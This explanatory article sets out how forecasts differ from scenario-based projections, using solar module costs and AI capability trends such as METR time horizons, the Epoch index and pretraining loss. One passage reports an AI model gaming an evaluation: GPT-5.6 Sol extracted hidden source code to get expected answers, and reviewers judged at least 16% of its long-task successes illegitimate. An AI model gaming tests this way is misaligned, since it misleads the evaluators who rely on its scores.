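# Forecasts and Scenario-Based Projections of Long-Run AI and Technology Progress

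## What is the difference between a forecast and a scenario-based projection?

A forecast is a statement of what is likely to happen, made using only the information available at the time. A scenario-based projection (a projection, for short) is a statement of what would follow if certain drivers took an assumed path. A driver is any quantity whose future course affects the outcome, such as the number of solar modules that factories produce or the computing power that companies use to train AI. A scenario is an internally consistent set of assumed paths for the drivers. Governments, companies and researchers use both forecasts and projections to plan around changing technologies, but they often use the same words for both, which makes it harder to judge later whether a statement was right.

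### Two statements about solar modules

The cost of solar modules, the panels that turn sunlight into electricity, fell from $256 per watt in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) to $0.82 in 2013. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) studied the cost records of 53 technologies to find out how reliable such trends are. They estimated a roughly 5% probability that a module in 2030 would cost at least as much as in 2013. This is a forecast because the estimate isn't conditional on a particular scenario.

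In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) related the same price to cumulative production, the total solar capacity that manufacturers have ever made. In their data, the price fell by about 23% with each doubling of cumulative production, an instance of Wright's law. They then assumed that cumulative production would keep growing at its past rate, doubling slightly more often than every two and a quarter years, which implies that the price falls by about 11% a year. If cumulative production grew half as fast, the price would fall by about 6% a year. Both figures are projections, because each holds only for a stated path of production.

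Farmer and Lafond's forecast can be checked in 2030. They gave a 5% chance that solar modules would cost more then than in 2013, after inflation. If modules do cost more, that would count against the forecast without refuting it, since events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen, and a fair judge would want to look at many such forecasts together. The forecast would have missed even if the price rose because a trade war closed half the world's factories, since the 5% was supposed to cover the risk of trade wars too.

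A projection applies only if its condition holds. If production had grown at half the assumed rate and the price had fallen by 6% a year, the projected 11% would not have been wrong. Showing that it was wrong would require a case where production followed the assumed path but the price did not. Such cases are rare, so in practice researchers use the actual production figures and check whether the method gives the right price. Lafond and colleagues did this for 51 products and technologies, working from past dates but using the later production figures. This is a fair test of the link between production and price, but it doesn't test whether anybody could have foreseen the production.

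### The distinction in notation

Let Y be the outcome of interest, K everything known today, and X the future path of the drivers. The notation p(Y | K) stands for the probability distribution of Y given K. Then:

- a forecast is p(Y | K);
- a projection is p(Y | K, X = x), where x is the assumed path.

Forecasts and scenario-based projections are both probability distributions, or should be. Lafond and colleagues, for example, put a 95% prediction interval (a range meant to contain the outcome with 95% probability) around their solar projection, just as one would around a forecast. Unlike a forecast, the projection leaves out any uncertainty about X, the scenario it assumes.

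The notation is also ambiguous about causation. "If production doubles" might mean that somebody observes it doubling, or that a government makes it double by paying for the modules. Lafond and colleagues regard the correlation between cost and cumulative production as well established but the causal link as unproven. Causation may also run the other way, since cheaper modules attract more buyers. An electricity company can use the correlation alone to guess next decade's prices, but a minister who wants to use it to justify a subsidy needs evidence that increasing production lowers costs.

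### How different fields use the words

Climate scientists have made this distinction most carefully. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, defines a climate prediction, or climate forecast, as an attempt to estimate how the climate will actually evolve from a particular starting state. It defines a climate projection as the simulated response of the climate to a scenario of emissions, greenhouse-gas concentrations and land use. The IPCC notes in its glossary that projections, unlike predictions, "are conditional on assumptions" that "may or may not be realized".

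In climate work, the distinction also follows lead time, which is how far ahead a statement applies. A US government page, *What is the difference between "climate prediction" and "climate projection"?*, puts predictions at a few months to a few years and projections at decades to centuries. This is because the climate's starting state soon stops being informative and emissions come to matter more. Lead time isn't part of the definition, since Farmer and Lafond's solar forecast extended 17 years ahead, and a projection of next year's sales under a new tax would still be a projection.

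The IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a glossary for users of its data centre, gives two senses of "projection": any description of the future and the pathway to it, and, more narrowly, a model-derived estimate of future climate. It also says that a projection branded "most likely" becomes a forecast or prediction, a distinction that applies well beyond climate. The label adds a claim about which path the drivers will take but doesn't change the calculation.

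Economists tend to call both "forecasts" and use an adjective to tell them apart. Lafond and colleagues call an extrapolation of the solar price over time an unconditional forecast, and the calculation from cumulative production a forecast conditioned on a given growth rate. An economist's conditional forecast is therefore a projection in the sense used here. Australian governments also publish projections, called "forward estimates", of revenue and spending for the years after the budget, supposing that existing policies stay in place and the economic assumptions hold. A change of policy makes these estimates out of date without making them wrong.

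The distinction between forecasts and projections is especially hard to maintain in demography. IPP's *Population projections* defines a projection as a statement of the form "if such trends continue, then such a population will result". In April 2026, the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) issued projections in which the country's population reaches 71.0 million in mid-2034, and warned that they "are not forecasts". Yet the ONS chose its main assumptions to reflect recent patterns, with advice from a panel of experts, and it recommends using the results to plan pensions, schools and hospitals. The 2034 figure was 72.2 million in the previous edition, and it fell largely because the ONS lowered its assumption for long-run net migration from 340,000 people a year to 230,000. The older figure was not wrong as a projection, since it only described what would follow from its assumptions,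 but anyone who planned schools around it might have been relying on it as a forecast.

The Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, calls the ONS's separation of projections from forecasts "a distinction without difference". It argues partly from the etymology of the two words, which proves little, but its complaint is more convincing as a description of how people use the numbers. The demographer Nathan Keyfitz described that use four decades earlier in *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting* (1984). He explained that a statistical agency cannot take responsibility for describing the future, so it vouches only for having worked out the consequences of its assumptions, and the user takes responsibility for treating the result as a forecast. This protects the agency while still giving the public a number it needs. The National Academies in the United States describe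 a similar arrangement, in which agencies publish high, medium and low variants, usually meant to cover the range of likely futures, and leave users to decide which assumptions they find most believable.

The United Nations has gone further towards forecasting but kept the older vocabulary, using "scenario" for both forecasts and projections. The "medium scenario" in its 2024 population figures is the mean of several thousand simulated trajectories and comes with prediction intervals. By the definitions above, it is a forecast. The same work also includes three scenarios that show how sensitive future population is to the adolescent birth rate, and these are projections in the strict sense.

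During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published four-week "forecasts" of hospitalisations and deaths, drawn from models with differing assumptions about social distancing. In *No uncertain terms*, a letter to *Physics Today*, Gan (2023) objected that these were really projections because, unlike tomorrow's snow, the results depended on how people and politicians behaved. This seems too strict. Human behaviour also affects the price of solar modules, and if that alone ruled out forecasting, no one could forecast technology at all. The test is whether the modellers left the behaviour as a stated condition or judged how people would actually behave. If a team publishes one number for next month's deaths and lets others score it against the deaths that occur, it has made a forecast, even if a poor one. Gan also reserves "prediction" for inferences made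 with certainty, such as the date of an eclipse, while the IPCC uses the word for estimates that are usually probabilistic. Gan is more convincing in reporting, from a 2009 survey of climate scientists, that specialists confuse the terms too.

### What a forecast takes for granted

Forecasts and projections both rest on assumptions. *Anticipating the Future* (2025), a short guide to the vocabulary, defines a forecast as a quantitative estimate based on past and current data. This definition is accurate but incomplete, because data about the past imply nothing about the future unless we assume that the future will resemble the past in some respect. Farmer and Lafond raise this objection through a sceptic who asks how anyone knows that the historical trend will continue.

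The solar example shows what the supposition amounts to. Let r be the yearly growth rate of cumulative production, μ the yearly rate of change of the price, and ω the percentage change in price that goes with a 1% rise in cumulative production (strictly, all three are in logarithms). If production grows steadily and Wright's law holds, then

μ = ω × r.

For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues found ω to be about −0.38 and r about 0.32, which gives a μ of −0.121. They got the same value when they measured μ directly from past prices, without using production data. So a forecaster who extends the trend in past prices implicitly assumes that production will keep growing at its historical rate. That assumption was contestable in 2017, because much of the literature Lafond and colleagues reviewed expected problems such as electricity storage to slow the spread of solar power.

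Farmer and Lafond partly answer the sceptic. They tested their method on past data from many technologies, including some whose trends had broken, and used its errors to set how wide their uncertainty should be. They need only assume, roughly, that trends of this kind will continue or break about as often, and as badly, as they have before, which is weaker than assuming the trend will continue. This assumption would fail if the drivers began to behave in a way not seen in the record.

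Projections can also be combined into a forecast. Someone with a projection for each plausible path of solar production, and a probability for each path, can weight the projections by those probabilities and add them together. The result is a forecast because it no longer assumes a particular path, though people dispute whether anyone can honestly supply the probabilities. A cruder method is to use only the projection for the path judged most likely, which ignores the chance that production takes another path. A forecast can't be turned back into projections. Nobody could work out from Farmer and Lafond's 5% alone what the price would be if governments doubled their purchases.

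### The quantities used for AI

For AI, the main driver in most of this work is compute, the amount of calculation developers use to train models or run research experiments on them. The unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single basic arithmetic operation. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) separates training compute, used to build the models, from experimental compute, used to find better methods. It leaves out the compute companies use to run finished models for customers.

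Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers get the same result with less compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at roughly 3.5-fold per year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. If a company tripled its training compute in a year when methods improved 3.5-fold, its effective compute would rise about tenfold.

The outcome, Y, is harder to measure because AI capability has no natural unit like dollars per watt. One option is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so they stop being informative once models solve nearly all the tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed an alternative, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of the tasks that an AI agent completes with a given reliability,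 usually 50%, where length is the time skilled people need, regardless of how long the AI takes. According to a blog review of the paper, METR paid people to attempt the tasks, took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length, and gave the same tasks to twelve models released between 2019 and 2025. The 50% time horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doubling about every seven months. This measure also has a ceiling, because it requires tasks that models still fail, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that even the enlarged task set contains relatively few of these for the latest models.

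One can repeat the solar exercise with these quantities. METR's researchers extended the past doubling rate from the 39-minute time horizon of OpenAI's o1 model and reached a time horizon of one month of human work about 4.8 years after o1's release, in 2029. They presented this as a naive extrapolation. They expected compute limits to slow the trend somewhat and the automation of AI research to speed it up, so their own forecast would have had to weigh these two effects.

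Whitfill and colleagues instead made the time horizon depend on compute. If compute keeps growing at its 2018–2025 rate, they also get a one-month horizon in 2029, for the same reason that the two solar calculations agreed. If compute follows the spending plan OpenAI had drawn up to 2030, then keeps growing at the slower rate of the plan's last year, the date moves to 2033. They call both results forecasts, but in the terms used here both are projections. Both also assume that AI systems do not begin to speed up AI research so much that compute is no longer the constraint. They describe the OpenAI scenario as primarily illustrative, and have put a tool online where anyone can enter a different compute path and see the resulting time horizon.

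## How is a forecast made from present conditions alone?

The simplest way to forecast a technology is to use only its own past record. Someone who wants to know what solar modules will cost in ten years can work out how fast the price has fallen and assume it will keep falling at that rate, without guessing how many modules factories will make or which governments will subsidise them. Estimating how wrong the forecast might be is harder. Farmer and Lafond derived a formula for the likely error and checked it with thousands of hindcasts, tests in which a method forecasts from a past date using only earlier data.

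### A random walk with drift

The forecast starts from the generalised version of Moore's law, the rule that a technology's cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. On a logarithmic scale, a constant percentage fall is a straight line. Real costs fluctuate around any such line, and a forecaster has to decide how to interpret the fluctuations.

Suppose a shortage of silicon makes solar modules unusually expensive one year. Most earlier researchers fitted a line through all the past prices and treated each departure from it as temporary, so they would expect the price to be back on the line the next year. Farmer and Lafond treat the departure as permanent. In their model,

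y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t),

where y(t) is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the drift (the average yearly change, which is negative when the cost is falling) and n(t) is a random shock. The shocks come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation K, so K measures how erratic the technology is. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Each year's cost starts from wherever the last year's shock left it, and after ten years the cost reflects ten years of drift plus the sum of ten shocks.

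The forecast for τ years ahead starts from today's cost and adds the estimated drift:

forecast of y(t + τ) = y(t) + τ × (estimated μ).

The estimate of μ is the average of the last m yearly changes. The intermediate years cancel, leaving (y(t) − y(t − m))/m, so only the first and last costs in the window matter. Undoing the logarithm gives the median future cost, which the actual cost is equally likely to exceed or fall below. On average, this method forecasts better than the fitted line, especially a few years ahead.

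If the shocks are independent of each other, the variance of the forecast error is

K² (τ + τ²/m).

The τ inside the brackets comes from future shocks. There are τ of them, each with variance K², and the variances of independent shocks add up. This part of the error would remain even if the forecaster knew the trend μ exactly. The τ²/m comes from misjudging μ. An average of m noisy changes has variance K²/m, and forecasting τ years ahead multiplies any error in μ by τ, and therefore its variance by τ². The two terms are equal when τ equals m, that is, when the forecaster looks as far ahead as the record goes back. At much shorter lead times the typical error grows with the square root of the lead time, and at much longer ones it grows in proportion to the lead time.

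### Ten years of solar prices

For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues estimated a drift of −0.121 and a K of 0.153 from 41 years of prices, which contain 40 yearly changes. Over ten years the drift adds up to −1.21, so the median forecast is e^(−1.21), or about 30%, of today's price. The variance of the error is 0.153² × (10 + 100/40), or about 0.29, and future shocks account for four-fifths of it. The standard deviation of the log price is the square root of the variance, about 0.54. That gives a 95% prediction interval from 10% to 86% of today's price, and a chance of a little over 1% that modules will cost more in ten years than they do now.

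Suppose the forecaster had only the last five yearly changes, and they gave the same drift and the same K. The median is still 30% of today's price, but the bracket in the formula grows from 12.5 to 30, the standard deviation rises to 0.84, and two-thirds of the variance comes from error in estimating the trend. Because K is also estimated from those five changes, the errors follow Student's t-distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution, and the expected squared error rises by a further factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). This factor is 2 when m is 5 and barely above 1 when m is 40. The 95% interval now runs from 3% to 300% of today's price, with an 11% chance of a rise, so a record this short supports little more than the forecast that solar modules will probably get cheaper.

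### Testing the formula on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond began with cost records for 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, among them nuclear electricity, crude oil and American corn. Most of the remaining 53 are industrial chemicals, but they also include transistors, DNA sequencing, beer and milk. For each technology, the researchers treated every possible past year as the present, estimated μ and K from the five preceding yearly changes, and forecast every later year in the record. This gave 8,212 possible forecasts, of which 6,391 were for no more than 20 years ahead. They used such a short window because it allowed more tests, knowing it would make each forecast worse.

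The cost of hard drives fell by more than 40% a year and was much more erratic than the cost of milk, which fell by 2% a year. To compare forecast errors across technologies, Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the technology's estimated K. If the model is right, the rescaled errors for a given lead time should follow the same distribution for every technology.

The errors grew with lead time about as the formula implies, but the average squared error was roughly twice what independent shocks would produce. The most likely reason is that shocks are correlated, so a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by letting a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the next year. With a θ of 0.63, the predicted errors matched the observed ones at nearly all lead times up to 20 years.

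This result is encouraging but a little weaker than it looks. Farmer and Lafond chose θ to fit the errors, so the overall size of the errors had to match, but a single value might not have fitted all 20 lead times. When they estimated θ from each technology's own record and averaged the results, they got only 0.25, which their statistical tests rejected as too low. They acknowledge that using the same θ for every technology is probably wrong. The higher value may also compensate for something the model leaves out, such as occasional changes in the drift.

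Farmer and Lafond also chose the technologies with hindsight. They judged which ones were improving from the whole record, which a forecaster in the past couldn't have seen. The first commercial nuclear power plant opened in 1956, two years before the first practical use of solar cells, and someone forecasting then might reasonably have expected both to get cheaper, but the cost of nuclear electricity later doubled or tripled. Including such technologies in the test would presumably have produced larger errors. Even among the 53 improving technologies, progress tended to be slower than forecast at lead times beyond 11 years, though fewer records are long enough to test this.

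Correlation between shocks widens the solar forecast. With a long record, it multiplies the variance by up to (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), which is 1.9 when θ is 0.63. The standard deviation ten years ahead rises from 0.54 to about 0.73, and the top of the 95% interval rises from 86% of today's price to about 124%. Farmer and Lafond gave a 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. With their estimates of μ and K but independent shocks, that chance would have been about 1%. Lafond and colleagues later used a θ of only 0.23 for the same technology, so the width of these intervals is rather uncertain.

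Farmer and Lafond also tried longer windows, up to 16 yearly changes, and the errors kept shrinking about as the formula implies. If the drifts of these technologies had changed often, old data would have misled the forecasts and the longer windows would have done worse. For costs, at least, it seems best to use all the available past data.

### Extending the trend in AI capability

METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that AI agents complete half the time, is the closest thing in AI to a price record. A constant doubling time is a constant drift in the logarithm, so the same reasoning applies. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of METR's time-horizon paper, reports a doubling time of seven months. That is a drift of about 1.2 a year, faster than for any of the 53 technologies. DNA sequencing, the fastest of them, had a drift of −0.84 and the highest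 K, and Farmer and Lafond found that, across all 53, technologies that improved faster tended to have larger shocks. If AI follows the same pattern, which is uncertain, its progress should be unusually hard to forecast.

The seven-month doubling time soon looked too long. METR had noted, based on about six models, that the trend might have sped up in 2024. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. After METR enlarged its task set, the blog post *METR Time Horizons* used the new results to estimate that recent models' horizons were doubling about every three and a half months. That is roughly tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold under the old trend. The latest estimate, reported in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, is 129 days for models since 2023, with a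 95% interval of 104 to 158 days.

For example, METR gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of 12 hours. Reaching a month of human work, about 167 hours, would take 3.8 more doublings. That is 27 months if each doubling takes seven months, or 16 months if each takes 129 days. The interval around the 129-day estimate gives a range of 13 to 20 months. These ranges account only for error in the drift, and a full prediction interval would also have to include the shocks.

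The measurements are also getting less reliable. According to Metavert, the 129-day estimate leaves out every newer leading model, so it cannot show whether the trend changed later in 2026. METR (2026) began to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but found that the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Among tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that measurement is becoming more difficult.

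That update added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse where the work needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, for instance, its staff found none of them useful. Changing the tasks makes the measure more realistic but the new results harder to compare with the old. Farmer and Lafond had the same trouble with television sets, which improved so much that prices from different decades hardly describe the same product.

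An alternative is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from dozens of benchmarks into a single score. Its units are arbitrary, and the best score has tended to rise by a steady number of points a year. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, used this trend to make a forecast on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. The top score was then 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Her median forecast for the end of 2026 was 169, almost exactly on trend. She was less willing to extend the time-horizon trend. Her median there was 24 hours, up from 4 hours 49 minutes, which implies a doubling about every five months, between the old rate and the recent one.

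*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee, Epoch AI) later put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at the top of the index with 166, three points short of Cotra's median. At the old rate, three points is a little over two months of progress. By November 2026 two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken the lead. A high score doesn't guarantee useful work, though. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried both on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and neither met Epoch's standard for employees.

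Forecasters can also extrapolate an input to AI instead of its results. At Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, multiplied yearly growth in computing power per dollar (1.5-fold), investment (2.5-fold) and algorithmic efficiency (3-fold). This gave 11.25-fold yearly growth in effective compute, which they rounded down to 10-fold, or a factor of 10 billion over ten years. Without the rounding, the ten-year figure would be about three times larger. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, which is one of the estimates they cite, the figure is a further thousand times larger. This is the τ²/m problem in an extreme form, and Genewein and colleagues concede that a median forecast may be of little use for decisions when growth is this fast.

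### When the trend itself changes

A single high score might be an ordinary shock, or it might be the first sign of a new drift. Nobody can tell which until more models come out. Looking back, researchers have found at least one real change in AI trends. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports that progress on several measures sped up around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024. These models write out long chains of working before they answer. One measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts at each coding problem and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

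METR reported another acceleration in November 2026, this time at Anthropic alone. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast (range about 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread by a pseudonymous writer, offers a less dramatic reading. The 2024 acceleration in the ECI came almost entirely from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's models had a similar twofold acceleration about a year later. On this view, each company sped up once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks well), and the later change at Anthropic needn't involve AI research speeding itself up.

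The forecast depends on which side of this disagreement is right. If Anthropic adopted a better training method, its progress has moved to a new, faster drift that a forecaster can extend. If AI is speeding up AI research, the drift should keep increasing, and a straight line extended from recent data will be too low.

The sharpest break of 2026 was in a different measure, pretraining loss. Before reinforcement learning, developers pretrain a language model by having it predict text. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the text that came next, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 because he wants companies to use loss as a shared measure of progress. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra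 and Denain (2026) at METR fitted two joined straight lines to the losses of the 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend put the speedup at four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

The contrast is partly due to how flat the earlier line was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, neither line is a reliable guide. The average since late 2022 might be a better one once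 OpenAI has finished catching up. Over that whole period, loss fell by roughly 0.05 a year, about a third of the recent rate. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it tested on a small amount of text.

Other measures didn't break from their trends at the same time. METR found no change in early 2026 in the ECI or in its own capability index. Techkoll reports that METR's researchers suggest models differ in how well they use long answers, which affects benchmark results but not loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, includes Anthropic's own loss curve, which also seems to have steepened in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Kaplan warns that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which would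 explain why reasoning models raised the ECI in 2024 while OpenAI's loss stayed nearly flat. A forecaster who tracked only the ECI or only loss would have put the other's turning point in the wrong year.

The error formula shows why such breaks do so much damage. If the drift changes by Δ just after the forecast date, the forecast misses by an extra Δ × τ, and the squared error grows with τ², just as it does when the forecaster misjudges the trend. A longer record reduces the error from a misjudged trend, because its variance has m in the denominator, but it doesn't reduce the extra error from a break. A long window also makes the forecaster slower to notice that the drift has changed. Someone who extended OpenAI's loss curve at the end of 2025 would have expected the curve to take seven years to fall as far as it would in one year at the new rate.

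A forecaster can shorten the window, as METR does when it reports a separate trend for models since 2023, but this makes the estimate noisier, as in the solar example with five yearly changes. A forecaster can also widen the intervals to allow for breaks, as Farmer and Lafond do. This works for solar modules because dozens of other technologies show how often breaks happen. AI has only a few series, most of them less than ten years old and many covering the same models, so the width of an interval for AI has to be based on technologies such as chemicals and hard drives or on somebody's judgement.

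### Forecasts by judgement

Experts may know of reasons for a trend to change that don't appear in past data, so many AI forecasts come from asking them. Experts have a mixed record in forecasting technology. Farmer and Lafond mention that, for several decades, forecasts of nuclear costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. They still recommend using expert judgement alongside statistics.

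*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, reviews forecasts of when AI will match people across most or all work. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, from 2023, the median date for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, was 2047, down from 2060 in the 2022 survey. The median for "full automation of labor" was 2116, down from 2164. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, so the respondents had important new information. Still, estimates whose median moves by 13 years or more in a single year can't have been very firmly held, and it would be unwise to treat 2047 as much more settled than 2060 was.

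The 69-year gap between the two questions is even harder to accept at face value. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation requires companies to deploy the machines after someone has built them. Some delay is plausible, since people may still prefer human priests or athletes, but it is hard to believe that machines could do every task better than humans for seven decades before taking over the last jobs. More likely, many respondents never compared their answers to the two questions. Even when the definition stays the same, the way a question is asked can move the median by 10 to 15 years. A survey might ask for the year by which an event has a 50% chance of happening, or for the chance that it happens by a given year. Both should lead to the same forecast, but they often don't. Because the effect of wording is about as large as the 13-year shift, it is only safe to compare surveys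 that asked the same question in the same way.

The organisers of a forecasting panel question the same sort of people repeatedly, and can include superforecasters, who have done unusually well in past forecasting tournaments. Asking the same question each time makes successive answers comparable, but the wording still affects the dates people give. For example, if the organisers tell the panel to assume that a milestone will arrive this century, the median date will be earlier, because panellists can't assign any probability to later dates or to the milestone never arriving.

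In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a rough probability. Other platforms, such as Metaculus, pool forecasts without trading. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, put the markets' central estimates in the 2030s. On Metaculus, forecasts of AI that meets stated tests of general ability had moved from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025. They are reassured that surveys, markets and models based on compute have all moved in the same direction. That agreement is some evidence, but the methods are less independent than it suggests, because the people who answer surveys and trade in markets read the same charts from METR and Epoch.

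In November 2026, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project moved their forecasts earlier within days of METR's report on Anthropic. In August, the most bullish of them had given a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029, meaning roughly that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all of them expected it in 2027. They took METR's findings to mean that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given that less than a 4% chance, and they reasonably decided it was more likely that the model was wrong than that something so improbable had happened. Most of the simple extrapolations they ran alongside the model gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

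These dates are about twenty years earlier than 2047, the date AI researchers gave for high-level machine intelligence. The milestones differ, since a machine that can replace AI researchers might still be unable to do most other jobs, and the researchers answered in 2023, before three more years of progress. For their date, Lifland and colleagues also assume that companies and governments won't deliberately slow AI development by much, even though they urge such a slowdown, so in this respect their forecast is a projection.

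## How does a projection turn assumed drivers into an outcome?

A projection needs a rule that links the driver to the outcome, and an estimate of how far the outcome is likely to deviate from that rule. Wright's law is the simplest rule for which researchers have worked out both. It is named after Theodore Wright, who in 1936 described how the cost per aeroplane fell as a factory built more of them.

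### Wright's law in yearly changes

Lafond and colleagues write the law in terms of changes from one year to the next:

y(t) − y(t − 1) = ω × [x(t) − x(t − 1)] + η(t).

Here y is again the logarithm of the cost, x is the logarithm of cumulative production and η is a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The equation has the same form as the random walk with drift, except that ω times the growth of cumulative production replaces the constant drift μ. Shocks are again permanent. If production stopped, the expected change in cost would be zero.

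Most earlier researchers fitted a straight line to the levels of x and y instead of their changes. Such a line can closely fit two steadily trending series even if they are unrelated. Lafond and colleagues found statistical warning signs of this problem in about half of their cases.

To estimate ω, they use

ω = (sum of X × Y) / (sum of X²),

where X and Y are the yearly changes in x and y. Suppose there are only two years of data. In one year X was 0.2 and Y was −0.10, and in the other X was 0.4 and Y was −0.14. The ratios of Y to X are −0.50 and −0.35, with a simple average of −0.425. The formula gives −0.076/0.20, or −0.38, because it puts four times as much weight on the year when production grew twice as fast. This is sensible, since a year in which production hardly grew contains little information about the effect of growth.

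Cumulative production is hard to measure because most records begin after factories have already made much of the product. Lafond and colleagues estimate the missing amount by dividing production in the first recorded year by its average annual growth rate. If a factory made 100 units that year and its output grew by 5% a year, they assume it had already made 2,000. For solar modules, the correction is negligible, at less than a megawatt. For milk, whose production grew by under 1% a year, it is huge and contributes to an ω of −2.6. Taken literally, this means that the cost of milk would fall by five-sixths if cumulative production doubled, which would take about a century at the historical growth rate.

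If a technology has no production record, forecasters have to assume a value for ω. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) includes Wright's law in cost estimates for fusion plants. The percentage fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production is one of the inputs, and it adds to the uncertainty of the result. Commercial fusion plants have no sales history, so engineers can only take this value from other products.

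### How wrong the projection can be

Suppose that production follows the assumed path exactly. The variance of the error τ years ahead is then

σ² × (τ + F²/P),

where F is the total growth in x that the scenario assumes over those τ years, and P is the sum of the squared yearly changes in x in the past record.

The τ term comes from future shocks, as it did for the random walk. The F²/P term comes from error in the estimate of ω, which has variance σ²/P. The projection multiplies that error by F, so a scenario with faster growth has a larger F and a larger error.

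### Two scenarios for solar modules

For solar modules, ω is −0.380 and σ is 0.145. The table below gives prices ten years ahead, assuming that shocks are independent. In the fast scenario, cumulative production keeps growing at its historical rate of 0.318 a year in logarithms, or about 37%. In the slow scenario, it grows by 0.10 a year, or about 10.5%.

| | Fast scenario | Slow scenario |
|---|---|---|
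| Cumulative production, relative to today | 24 times | 2.7 times |
| Median price, relative to today | 30% | 68% |
| Standard deviation of the log price | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| 95% prediction interval | 11% to 80% | 28% to 170% |
| Chance that modules cost more than today | under 1% | 21% |

The medians follow directly from ω. In the fast scenario, x grows by 3.18 over the ten years, so the median price is e^(−0.380 × 3.18), or 0.30, of today's. In the slow scenario, x grows by 1, so the median is e^(−0.380), or 0.68, of today's. The intervals overlap considerably, and a price half of today's would be unremarkable in either scenario. Allowing for the modest correlation between shocks that Lafond and colleagues found would widen both intervals and raise the chance of a price increase to about 2% in the fast scenario and 24% in the slow one.

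The slow scenario implies a sharp drop in factory output. When cumulative production grows by 37% a year, the latest year's output makes up about 27% of the total. For cumulative production to grow by only 10.5% the next year, factories would have to cut their output by about 60%, and at that growth rate output would take more than nine years to recover. If output instead stayed at its present level, cumulative production would still rise 3.7-fold in ten years, and the median price would fall to 61% of today's. Anyone choosing a growth rate for cumulative production should check the annual output it implies.

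### Why the past can't tell Wright's law from Moore's

The fast scenario's median is 30% of today's price, the same as the random-walk forecast's, and its interval is nearly the same. The medians match because the drift μ equals ω × r when production grows at a steady rate r, as Sahal pointed out in 1979. Lafond and colleagues show that the errors match too. With steady growth, F is τr and P is mr², where m is the number of past yearly changes, so F²/P reduces to τ²/m, as in the random walk.

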